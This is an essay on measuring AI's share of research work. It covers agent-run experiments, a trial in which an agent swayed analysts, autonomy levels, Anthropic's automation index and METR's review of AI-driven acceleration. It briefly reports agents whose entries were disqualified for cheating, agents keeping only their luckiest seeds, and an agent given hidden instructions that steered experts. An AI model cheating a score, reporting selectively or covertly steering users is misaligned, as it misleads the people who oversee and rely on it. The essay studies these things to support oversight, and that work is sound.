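of that improvement was missing when people left out a few vague suggestions, such as reweighting the training data. There was only one team of agents in each condition, so some of the difference may be luck.

The gap between 97% and 23% does not fairly measure who designs better experiments. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from.

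Credit also depends on the result. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths problems and 47% on coding problems, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. Their next best recovered 75% on maths and made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it made no clear difference. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% on the chat data. They also suspect that they themselves applied it badly. If they are right on both points, people deserve some of the blame for the failure, and the 97% method has never been tested in production.

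Any one-word label would misrepresent this project. "Autonomous" leaves out that people chose the score and starting directions and looked for cheating. "AI-assisted" wrongly suggests that people devised the methods. A fair description takes three sentences: "People chose the problem, models, data, score and starting directions. Agents devised the methods and designed and ran the experiments. People disqualified entries that cheated and tested the methods on new data."

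The same division appears in a follow-up from August 2026, in which Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception. Claude worked autonomously, but researchers had developed the measures of success.

### Forty proposals and one paper

Suppose an AI tool proposes 40 experiments. A researcher picks eight to run, one of them gives a clear result, and the team publishes it. The team can truthfully say that the design in the paper is entirely the AI's. But a reader who sees only the paper may conclude that the AI can design publishable experiments without help, when only one of its 40 proposals was published, after a person had filtered them.

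That record is uncertain, because nobody knows what the 32 unused proposals would have shown. The researcher may have picked the only good one or rejected five better ones. Counting the options measures the size of the choice, as it did for the four versions of the data loader, but not its value. To estimate that, the team could run a random sample of the rejected proposals. If one in eight of those also succeeds, the researcher's choice was no better than random selection.

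People who screen research ideas can discard good ones. In the weak-to-strong study, agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. If the researchers had approved each idea in advance, they would have appeared more in control of the project but might have found less.

Selection can also produce a result out of nothing. If none of the eight ideas works, but each experiment has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck, the chance of at least one apparent success is

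$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%.$$

If an experiment includes 40 independent tests at the 5% significance level and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 87%. It is pointless to decide whether a person or an AI deserves credit for a significant result found this way until someone has repeated the experiment.

Agents select after the fact too. Some agents in the weak-to-strong study trained the same model many times with different random seeds (the numbers that set the chance elements of a training run), kept the version that happened to perform best, and used it to train the next model. An agent that presents 40 proposals may have dropped 100 others before anyone saw them.

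Shares of published work have the same weakness. Suppose people propose 10 experiments in a year and AI proposes 200, and the team publishes five from each. AI designed half the published experiments, but one in 40 of its proposals reached publication, compared with one in two human proposals. The AI's share could rise because the tool produces more proposals, even if their average quality doesn't improve.

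A team that credits AI with a design should therefore disclose:

- how many proposals came from AI and how many from people
- how many of each the team ran, and how many failed
- who chose among them, and on what grounds
- whether they chose before or after seeing results

Collecting these numbers used to require unusual discipline, since researchers tend to publish their successes and forget the rest. Agents make it easier. Wen and colleagues point out that their agents recorded every negative result and dead end by default. The team also kept the important logs outside the agents' workspaces so that no agent could delete them by accident.

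### Could the AI have chosen better?

Much of experimental design is deciding what to try next, and Anthropic has tested its models on this. It picked 129 moments from Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher had taken a detour that sent the session off course. Each model saw only the work before the detour and suggested a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

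Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight or nine points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The 64% does not mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when they had gone wrong. On a control set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose a fraction $d$ of all decisions resemble the difficult set and the rest resemble the control set. The AI's suggestion would then win

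$$0.64\,d + 0.20\,(1 - d)$$

of the comparisons. This reaches 50% only if researchers go off course in about 68% of their decisions. If they do so in 10%, the AI wins 24%.

The control set is also somewhat reassuring about the judge, which evidently does not always favour Claude's suggestions. But hindsight is still a problem. The judge has information that the researcher's step led nowhere, while nobody carried out the model's step, so the untested suggestion may look better just because it differs from one that failed. A stronger test would carry out both steps for some of the moments, then ask researchers to compare the outcomes without knowing who proposed which step.

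The main limit for attribution is that the researchers never saw these suggestions. The experiment therefore measures what AI could have contributed to their work, and it provides no evidence that AI made 64%, or any other share, of the decisions.

### Experts who took the agent's side

When an agent gives its opinion during the work, researchers may adopt it without recording that they did. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial with 50 analysts who specialise in estimating cause and effect from data. Each analyst used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

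The analysts had to make four choices on the way, each with two defensible options:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare farms before and after they joined, or to compare members and non-members directly and adjust for their differences
- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the full membership
- whether to weight every farm equally or by its production

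For every choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent argued honestly for that option, and it had hidden instructions to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other one.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Pure chance would give 50%, so some of that agreement is coincidence. Let $q$ be the share of choices in which the analyst would have taken whichever side the agent took. In the rest, the analyst ignores the agent and agrees with the coin flip half the time:

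$$q + \frac{1 - q}{2} = 0.86, \qquad \text{so } q = 0.72.$$

Under this simple model, the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices. This matches the trial's estimate that an agent's support for an option made an analyst 72 percentage points more likely to choose it.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Usually, analysts had not taken a side. The agent stated its view first in 77% of the decisions, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

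The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant. But the four earlier choices largely determined the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips behind those choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Someone counting decisions might classify such choices as execution, but in data analysis they can determine what the study finds.

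The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Session logs would be better evidence, but only if the attribution rule accounts for who argued for an option first.

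A research team may defer less than these analysts did. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The data were also synthetic, and a researcher who has spent a year on one question probably has firmer views. The agent also had instructions to argue for one side. The researchers running the study registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but that timing is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 86% against 50%.

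Agents favor certain options even without an assigned side. KIberblick reports that one such agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Teams that use the same model may therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

The trial does not show that researchers should work without agents. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with the agent, which took a median of 65 minutes, and in 55% of those done without it, which took a median of 90 minutes. But the group without the agent had only 11 people, and according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), they had chosen to work that way. They may have differed from the others in skill or motivation.

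KIberblick suggests that analysts write down which way they lean before prompting the agent. This gives them a better chance of thinking independently and creates the dated note needed for attribution. If the final choice matches the note, the team has good grounds for crediting the person. If the choice changed after the agent responded, the agent deserves some of the credit, even though a person approved it.

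### Forms that grade AI's part by stage

Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, required AI systems to be the main authors of its papers and asked the human co-authors to disclose who had done what. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, describe the form. Authors gave one of four grades to each of four stages (hypothesis, experimental design and implementation, analysis, and writing):

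| Grade | Who did the work |
|---|---|
| A | People did at least 95% |
| B | People did 50–95% |
| C | AI did 50–95% |
| D | AI did at least 95% |

Of the 253 complete submissions, 23.3% reported grade D at every stage, compared with 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better work tended to involve people more. However, these percentages work out to only about 59 submissions with a D at every stage, of which about seven were accepted. That is an acceptance rate of 12%, against roughly 21% for the others, and with so few papers the difference could easily be chance. The share of papers with a C or D at every stage was almost the same among submissions (56.7%) as among accepted papers (55.3%).

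The grades are self-reports, so they have the weaknesses that the analyst experiment exposed. Authors had a reason to grade AI's contribution generously, since the conference wanted AI-led papers. It is also hard to define 95% of a hypothesis.

Grading each stage separately is still much more informative than giving the whole paper one label. People tended to contribute more to hypotheses and design, while AI had more autonomy in analysis and writing, and a single grade would hide that difference.

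The written explanations are often more useful than the grades. *LECTOR* (2025), a paper on scheduling revision for learners, explains in its completed form that people supplied the initial direction and some existing papers, and that AI did the rest of the work on the hypothesis. AI also did the design, coding, runs and analysis, and people reviewed the analysis. This is enough to fill in most of the six steps above. But the form puts design, coding and running in a single stage, so a paper in which a person designed the experiment and an agent ran it would get one grade for both. The form also has no separate stage for choosing which results to report.

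*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes disclosing AI use without percentages. Papers would declare which types of work involved AI, such as suggesting hypotheses, designing experiments or generating code. They would also name the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution and specify the model version, its settings and its system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before the user's first message). In the analyst experiment, the agent's preference came from its system prompt, which the analysts could not have disclosed because they never saw it. The proposal's weakness is that a yes or no for each type of work resembles the any-AI rule, so the usefulness of the disclosure depends on how much detail authors add.

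Combining the two approaches would work better than using either alone. For each of the six steps, a team could report a grade, a one-sentence explanation and the person who checked the work. It could also report the number of proposals, runs and submissions behind the published result.

*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) gives part of this information for a paper on training neural networks. The researchers used their agent system to automate parts of the work, checked and edited the manuscript themselves, and took responsibility for its methods and claims. They also say that they submitted only one paper to the ALIFE 2026 conference, which accepted it. Without the number of submissions, a reader could not tell whether the accepted paper was the only attempt or one of 20. The number of ideas and drafts that came before the submission would be just as useful for judging the system.

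## Rating research tasks by how much of them AI did

A company can rate all its research much as authors rated their Agents4Science papers. It lists the tasks that make up the research, rates how much of each one AI does, and reports the share of tasks at each level. The ratings then include work that produces little or no code, such as making a decision or spending a day diagnosing a failed run.

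### Epoch AI's task list and six levels

Economists already track automation this way with O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 US jobs and the tasks in each. Its descriptions are too broad for AI research. For example, it lists "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software" as one task for computer research scientists, which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list made for AI companies, with more than sixty tasks grouped into the six phases that OpenAI used to sort its agents' output. In the "run" phase, one task under monitoring training runs is to catch problems as they emerge.

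Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5:

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy for looking something up, brainstorming or polishing a write-up, but the work goes on as before |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
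| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI compiled the list from earlier literature and its own brainstorming, and describes its ratings as quite subjective. It split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. It divided tasks that need research "taste" especially finely, because people disagree most about those.

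### Where collaborating ends and leading begins

Suppose a model's test score falls after an update. Finding the cause is an AL3 task if a researcher asks an agent to compare the old and new answers, reads them, suspects the marking script, has the agent test it, and works out from the results what went wrong. It is an AL4 task if the researcher types "find out why the score fell" and the agent checks the data, settings and marking script, then returns with a cause and a repair. The researcher then asks for one more check and approves the work.

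The agent may have written every line of code in both cases, which would make the AI-written share 100%. The cases differ in who decided where to look, so the boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters most for an autonomy figure.

AL4 is also hard to apply. It allows a person to correct the agent's course, but Epoch AI's short definition doesn't specify how many corrections turn supervision into close direction. Counting prompts doesn't work, because a single long prompt can contain a complete plan that leaves the agent nothing to decide. A team could instead reserve AL4 for tasks where the agent chose the approach and nobody overrode that choice.

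A single rating also hides gradual change in a recurring task. If a team investigates 30 falling scores in a month and the agent leads 14 of the investigations, a rating based on the most common way of working is AL3. If the agent had led 16 of them, the whole task would be rated AL4. Reporting the share of investigations at each level would show this gradual change.

Readers can also take "leads" to mean more than the definition supports. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the shift from collaborating to leading as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. But a task can reach AL4 while people make every such decision, since a person still chooses what to ask for. Choosing what to study is a separate task, in the phase Epoch AI calls "decide", so a company that wants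 to show whether AI is setting its research direction should publish the levels for each phase.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic applied the six levels to its own work in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the result alongside measures of how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. The R&D Automation Index works in four steps:

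1. Anthropic draws about 15,000 tasks from its internal records.
2. It groups them into 542 nodes, each covering a type of work.
3. Claude investigates how the company does each type of work.
4. A separate Claude assigns a level from AL0 to AL5.

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, over 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Subtraction gives the rest:

| Level | Share of the work in August 2026 |
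|---|---|
| AL5 | None |
| AL4 | 26% |
| AL3 | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Less than 10% |

In February, Claude had led under 1%.

The index is a useful correction to the figure for merged code. Claude was already writing more than 80% of that code in May, but by the company's own ratings, people were still closely directing most of the work three months later.

### Errors at the boundary

Most of the work sits just below AL4, so the 26% depends heavily on how the judge treats borderline cases. Let $f$ be the share of lower-level work that the judge wrongly rates AL4, and $m$ the share of true AL4 work that it rates lower. The correction used for authorship classifiers also works here:

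$$\text{true AL4 share} = \frac{0.26 - f}{1 - m - f}.$$

| Lower-level work rated AL4 ($f$) | AL4 work rated lower ($m$) | True AL4 share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 9% |
| 2% | 30% | 35% |

These error rates are invented, but the February result helps narrow them. If the judge had wrongly promoted 10% of lower-level work to AL4 that month, it would have reported an AL4 share of at least about 10%, but it reported under 1%. Assuming Anthropic used the same judge in both months, that judge did not often rate lower-level work as AL4.

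The judge may have made more mistakes in August even though it hadn't changed. Tasks at AL1 or AL2 are easy to tell from AL4, but a task that an agent nearly leads is easy to misjudge. As agents improve, more tasks are borderline, so the error rate can rise.

The boundary can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose AI completes 45% of a typical task at a company in February, 64% in August and 83% the following February. Tasks vary around those averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a task counts as AI-led once AI completes 70% of it. The AI-led share then rises from 0.6% to 27% to 90%, although AI's part in the typical task grew by 19 points each time.

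This matters for anyone extending the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. The invented company shows how a rise that fast could happen while the pace of progress stayed the same. But if AI there completed only 70% of the typical task by the second February, the AI-led share would be 50% instead of 90%. Full automation is even harder to project because none of the work in August was at AL5, the level that needs no supervision, so the index provides a trend only for supervised work.

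### Claude as a judge of Claude's work

A model judge makes the index possible, since few companies could pay people to investigate 15,000 tasks every few months. It also applies the same written definitions to every team, which managers rating their own staff might not do.

Claude may be biased in favour of Claude when it acts as the judge. In Anthropic's test of research decisions, the judge did not always side with Claude, which is somewhat reassuring. But that test involved comparing two proposals, while the index involves judging how closely somebody directed a piece of work.

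Using a separate Claude to assign the level protects against some errors. The second Claude did not do the investigation, so it has no earlier conclusions to bias it and may recognize that the evidence doesn't support a high rating. But it cannot correct for evidence the investigator never found, and two copies of a model are likely to misinterpret the same evidence.

The records may cause more error than favouritism does. An agent leaves a log of each file it opened and each command it ran, often followed by a fluent summary. A researcher who spends a morning deciding which of two test sets to trust may leave only the message "use the second one". To a judge, this looks like a high-level request followed by hours of independent work by the agent, so the judge may rate the task AL4 when it should be AL3.

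Work that leaves no record may never enter the list. A list built from documents, tickets and logs would probably miss a conversation in which two researchers abandon a project, even though that conversation could save a month of computing. Both problems raise AI's measured share. AI use can also go unrecorded, but this is probably the smaller gap at a company whose staff work mainly with its own agents.

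People who know the work should therefore rate a sample of it without seeing Claude's answers. Agreement between them and the judge needs careful reading, because so much of the work is at two neighbouring levels. A judge that gave AL3 to everything would be within one level of the right answer for more than 90% of the work. Exact agreement is a better test, but chance alone produces a lot of it. Suppose two raters each give AL4 to 26% of tasks, AL3 to 66% and something lower to 8%, entirely at random. Treating the lower levels as one group, they would agree on

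$$0.26^2 + 0.66^2 + 0.08^2 \approx 51\%$$

of tasks. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, subtracts this. If the judge and a person agreed on 80% of tasks, it would be

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.59,$$

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample should include many tasks that the judge placed at AL3 or AL4, since mistakes between those two levels change the headline figure.

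The best human raters would be the researchers who did the tasks and an outsider. The researchers know what they considered and rejected, and the outsider has less reason to flatter them or the model. Adding a judge from another company would cost little. Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. It expects them to monitor metrics such as these, so they would be well placed to run the comparison.

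### One task list for every month

To compare February with August, Anthropic needs the same list of tasks in both months. Otherwise the AI-led share could rise just because somebody added a few tasks that agents do well. But research changes quickly, so a list made in one month fits other months less well.

Take a list of ten tasks drawn up in February, when AI leads none of them. By August it leads four, so the fixed list gives 40%. In the meantime the company has started five new kinds of work. If people do all five, perhaps checking agents' reports and deciding what agents may access, the AI-led share of everything the company now does is

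$$\frac{4}{15} \approx 27\%.$$

If agents lead all five, perhaps testing thousands of small variations that nobody would have tried by hand, it is $9/15 = 60\%$.

Using August's task list for February has the reverse problem. Some of the tasks would barely have existed six months earlier, so the judge would have to rate them from very little evidence. To address this, a company can publish two results for each pair of months, one using the earlier list and one using the later. If both show a similar rise, the choice of list matters little.

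Tasks can also disappear. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo that summarises key findings, which AI systems may not need to do if they can share results in other ways. It also warns that future systems might improve AI in ways that look nothing like today's human research. A list based on people's work would then miss the most important activity, and the index could stay level while automation increased.

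According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), Anthropic also suggests that other developers measure themselves the same way. Comparing the results would require a common list of tasks and a common judge. If each company drew tasks from its own records and had its own model rate them, a ten-point gap between two companies could come from the lists or the models instead of the research.

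### Counting tasks or hours

The AI-led share also depends on how much weight each task gets. Consider an invented week with ten tasks:

| Type of task | Number | Hours each | Total hours | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, such as fixing a graph or restarting a job | 4 | 2.5 | 10 | AL4 |
| Large, such as designing an experiment | 6 | 15 | 90 | AL3 |

AI led 40% of the tasks, but those tasks took up 10% of the hours. Small tasks with a clear endpoint are the easiest to hand over to AI, so counting tasks will often make AI look more autonomous than counting hours.

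The more time AI saves on the tasks it leads, the less those tasks count when weighted by the hours people actually spend. Weighting by the hours each task would have taken by hand avoids this bias. If the four small AI-led tasks would have taken 40 hours and the six large ones 120, the AI-led share is $40/160 = 25\%$. However, someone has to estimate those hours, and such estimates have proved unreliable in METR's studies.

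Neither measure reflects how important each task is. One of the large tasks might be choosing the data for a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars, and the other five might matter very little.

Even a plain count can change with how finely the list divides tasks, though the work stays the same. If the person making the list splits each small task in two, AI leads eight of 14 tasks, or 57%. Epoch AI divides tasks that need taste especially finely, which tends to lower AI's share because it adds tasks that people are likely to keep for longer. Grouping tasks into nodes doesn't remove the problem, because a node for restarting jobs and a node for choosing training data would still need weights.

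A company should therefore publish the share both by count and by estimated hours, with the weights for each phase. Readers should not take 26% to mean about a quarter of anyone's working time unless the weights support that.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

An index of autonomy cannot measure how much AI speeds up research. The best outside evidence on that question for Anthropic comes from two reviews that METR published on 5 November 2026.

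METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work with the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the evidence included staff surveys and results from unreleased models.

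METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

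Access to unreleased models made a difference. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. But the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR leaves open whether Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

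News reports overstated the scope of METR's estimate. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the estimate covers well-specified tasks, and much of the evidence comes from problems with clear answers. Progress on messier work may have been slower.

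METR also had to separate AI's part from other causes. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, while suspecting that other factors had played a larger role in late 2025. This 80% has no connection with the 80% of merged code that Claude wrote in May. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI's contribution is

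$$0.80 \times (2 - 1) = 0.8,$$

and the pace without it would have been 1.2. With METR's lower and upper figures, AI adds between 0.24 and 1.6 to the old pace, even if the 80% is exactly right. The comparison is with a period when researchers were already using AI, so it doesn't measure the total benefit of having AI.

Very little of this gain seems to come from AI working alone. Globaia, an educational website, says METR found that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people. METR found no highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although it saw "signs of life". That fits an index with nothing at AL5 and most of the work at AL3. The AI-led share is therefore a poor guide to the speed-up. If agents save a researcher half a day on each of twenty closely directed tasks, research gets faster while the AI-led share stays at zero.

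### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR was free to publish its highest-level findings about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

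The redactions affect some claims more than others. Readers can examine the benchmark trend and its range, but they have much less evidence for the 80% figure, which was a tentative judgement even for people who had seen the data. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR describes much of the hidden evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

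### A threshold close to the estimate

The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concerns the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further and concludes from the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appears to have been crossed.

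Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The uncertainty is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, yet the public report put the speed-up below two.

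In May, METR (2026) raised a related objection to Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that the staff survey it cited provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and the framing was a problem. The index covers hundreds of types of work, which addresses the lack of detail, but it replaces the staff's judgement with Claude's.

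If a regulator limited AI-led work, small differences in that judgement would matter. August's 26% would exceed a 25% limit, for example, but if all 542 nodes had equal weight, rating six of them AL3 instead of AL4 would bring the company back under it.

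## Combining the evidence into a figure that can be checked

Each kind of evidence errs in its own way, and a source that makes the AI-written share too low can still make AI look too autonomous:

| Evidence | What it captures | What it misses | AI-written share | Autonomy figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-author tags | Commits that an agent made and signed | AI code that people committed by hand | Usually too low, but too high if every tagged line counts | Too high if a tag counts as autonomy |
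| Tool logs | Edits by the logged tool | Pasted text, other tools, old sessions | Too low for matched lines, too high for accepted lines | Usually too high, because people think outside the session |
| Authorship classifiers | Style of the code and message | Unfamiliar agents, mixed files | Either way, as error rates drift | No evidence |
| Self-reports | Sources of ideas, work without code | Exact amounts, small choices by AI | Either way | Often too low for ideas |
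| Notes, proposals and run logs | Who suggested, rejected and chose | Conversations, unrecorded failures | Little effect | Too high if AI's failed proposals are missing |
| Rated tasks | Work of every kind, by phase | Tasks that left no record | Not measured | Probably too high |

These sources overlap, so a team can't simply add or average them. Instead, it can use a source that takes little effort to collect for every commit, then have people check a random sample closely enough to learn how often that source is wrong.

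Searching for tags is easy but can miss much of what agents wrote. Amplifying's *Methodology* describes an index that tracks 34 coding agents on public GitHub, and 12 of them leave no mark that the index can detect. If a team used one of those 12, a search for tags would find nothing, however much the agent wrote.

### An invented month of 1,000 commits

Suppose a research team merges 1,000 commits in a month. It could estimate AI's share in five steps:

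1. Fix the rule and the whole. Here a commit counts as AI-written if AI wrote more than half of its surviving lines, and the whole is every commit that reached the main branch, leaving out merge commits and generated files.
2. Count the commits that carry an agent's tag, or that match a tool log. The team finds 500 tagged commits.
3. Audit random samples of both groups. Among 50 tagged commits, auditors find 5 in which AI did almost nothing except write the message. Among 100 untagged ones, they find 30 that AI wrote.
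4. Correct the count, using the rates from the audit.
5. Report the result as a range.

The correction is

$$500 \times \frac{45}{50} + 500 \times \frac{30}{100} = 450 + 150 = 600,$$

so AI wrote about 60% of the month's commits. Tags alone gave 50%, because they wrongly credited AI with about 50 commits and missed about 150. Both audits are necessary. If the team had checked only the tagged commits, it would have reported 45%, and if it had checked only the untagged ones, 65%. The method resembles the correction for a classifier's errors, except that the error rates come from the same month's work.

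The range allows for luck in which commits the auditors happened to draw. A share $p$ from a random sample of $n$ commits has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. That is 4.2 percentage points for the tagged sample and 4.6 for the untagged one. Each group makes up half the month, so the standard error of the total is

$$\sqrt{(0.5 \times 0.042)^2 + (0.5 \times 0.046)^2} \approx 0.031.$$

The 95% range is $60\% \pm 1.96 \times 3.1$ points, or roughly 54–66%. In a large codebase, halving the width of that range would take about four times as many audited commits.

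The team should draw the sample after the month ends, so that nobody knows in advance which commits will get a close look. An outsider could supply the random numbers, which would stop the team from redrawing the sample until it liked the result.

Counting whole commits is crude when many of them are mixed, so the auditors should also record how many lines AI wrote in each. Suppose the 50 tagged commits contain 6,000 lines, 4,800 of them from AI, and the 100 untagged ones contain 4,000 lines, 600 of them from AI. Each audited commit stands for ten tagged commits or five untagged ones, so AI's share of the lines is

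$$\frac{10 \times 4{,}800 + 5 \times 600}{10 \times 6{,}000 + 5 \times 4{,}000} = \frac{51{,}000}{80{,}000} \approx 64\%.$$

A single huge commit can distort this version. If the sample included a 5,000-line tagged commit, that commit would represent 50,000 lines. The team should audit all very large commits and sample only from the rest.

### Why the 60% is not an autonomy figure

The 60% includes commits that AI wrote after a person had decided exactly what to write. To find out how often AI also did the planning, the auditors study 60 of the AI-written commits. They can reuse commits they have already identified if they preserve the proportion of tagged to untagged ones. An estimated 450 of the 600 AI-written commits carry tags, so 45 of the 60 should too. The auditors take all 45 from the tagged sample and a random 15 of the 30 from the untagged one.

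They find 12 commits that AI had also planned, meaning that it chose what to change and what would count as finished. As a share of all the month's commits, that is

$$\frac{12}{60} \times 60\% = 12\%,$$

with a 95% range of roughly 6–18%.

| Who planned and wrote the commit | Commits | Share of the month |
|---|---|---|
| AI planned it and wrote it | 120 | 12% |
| A person planned it and AI wrote it | 480 | 48% |
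| A person wrote it | 400 | 40% |

A company that reported the 60% as autonomous work would count 480 commits that a person had planned and overstate the autonomous share fivefold. The two shares can also move in opposite directions. If AI wrote 80% of the next month's commits but planned only a tenth of those, the authorship figure would rise by 20 percentage points while the share that AI both planned and wrote would fall from 12% to 8%.

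Even the 12% needs a careful description. It leaves out commits that a person typed from an AI's plan, because the auditors looked for AI planning only in AI-written work. It also doesn't rule out that a person reviewed all 120 commits line by line before merging them. One plan can lead to many commits, so the 120 might come from five projects or fifty.

### How auditors decide who did what

For each sampled commit, auditors can look for earlier agent sessions that edited the same files and compare their text with the commit. They can then ask the engineer about anything the logs don't settle, preferably within a few days. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report similarly combined existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. The review also tried to indicate which of its conclusions relied on non-public evidence, and an authorship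 audit could similarly record the basis for each decision.

The auditors should read the session before the interview, because people often leave out the agent's influence when they explain their choices, as the analysts in the farming trial did. They should also work from copies with the co-author tags removed, because the audit is meant to test whether the tags are right, and seeing one may lead an auditor to expect AI work.

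Two people should rate each commit separately. Suppose they do this for the 100 untagged commits:

| | Second rater: AI | Second rater: person |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: AI | 26 | 7 |
| First rater: person | 5 | 62 |

They agree on 88 commits. The first rater credits AI with 33 commits and the second with 31, so they would agree on

$$0.33 \times 0.31 + 0.67 \times 0.69 \approx 56.5\%$$

by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts chance agreement, is

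$$\frac{0.880 - 0.565}{1 - 0.565} \approx 0.72.$$

The raters then go through the 12 disputed commits together and credit four to AI, which gives the 30 in the worked month. The month's estimate would have been 58% if they had credited none of the 12 to AI, and 64% if they had credited all of them. The 54–66% range doesn't include this uncertainty. A team should publish the raters' level of agreement from before the discussion, since almost any two colleagues can reach full agreement if they talk for long enough.

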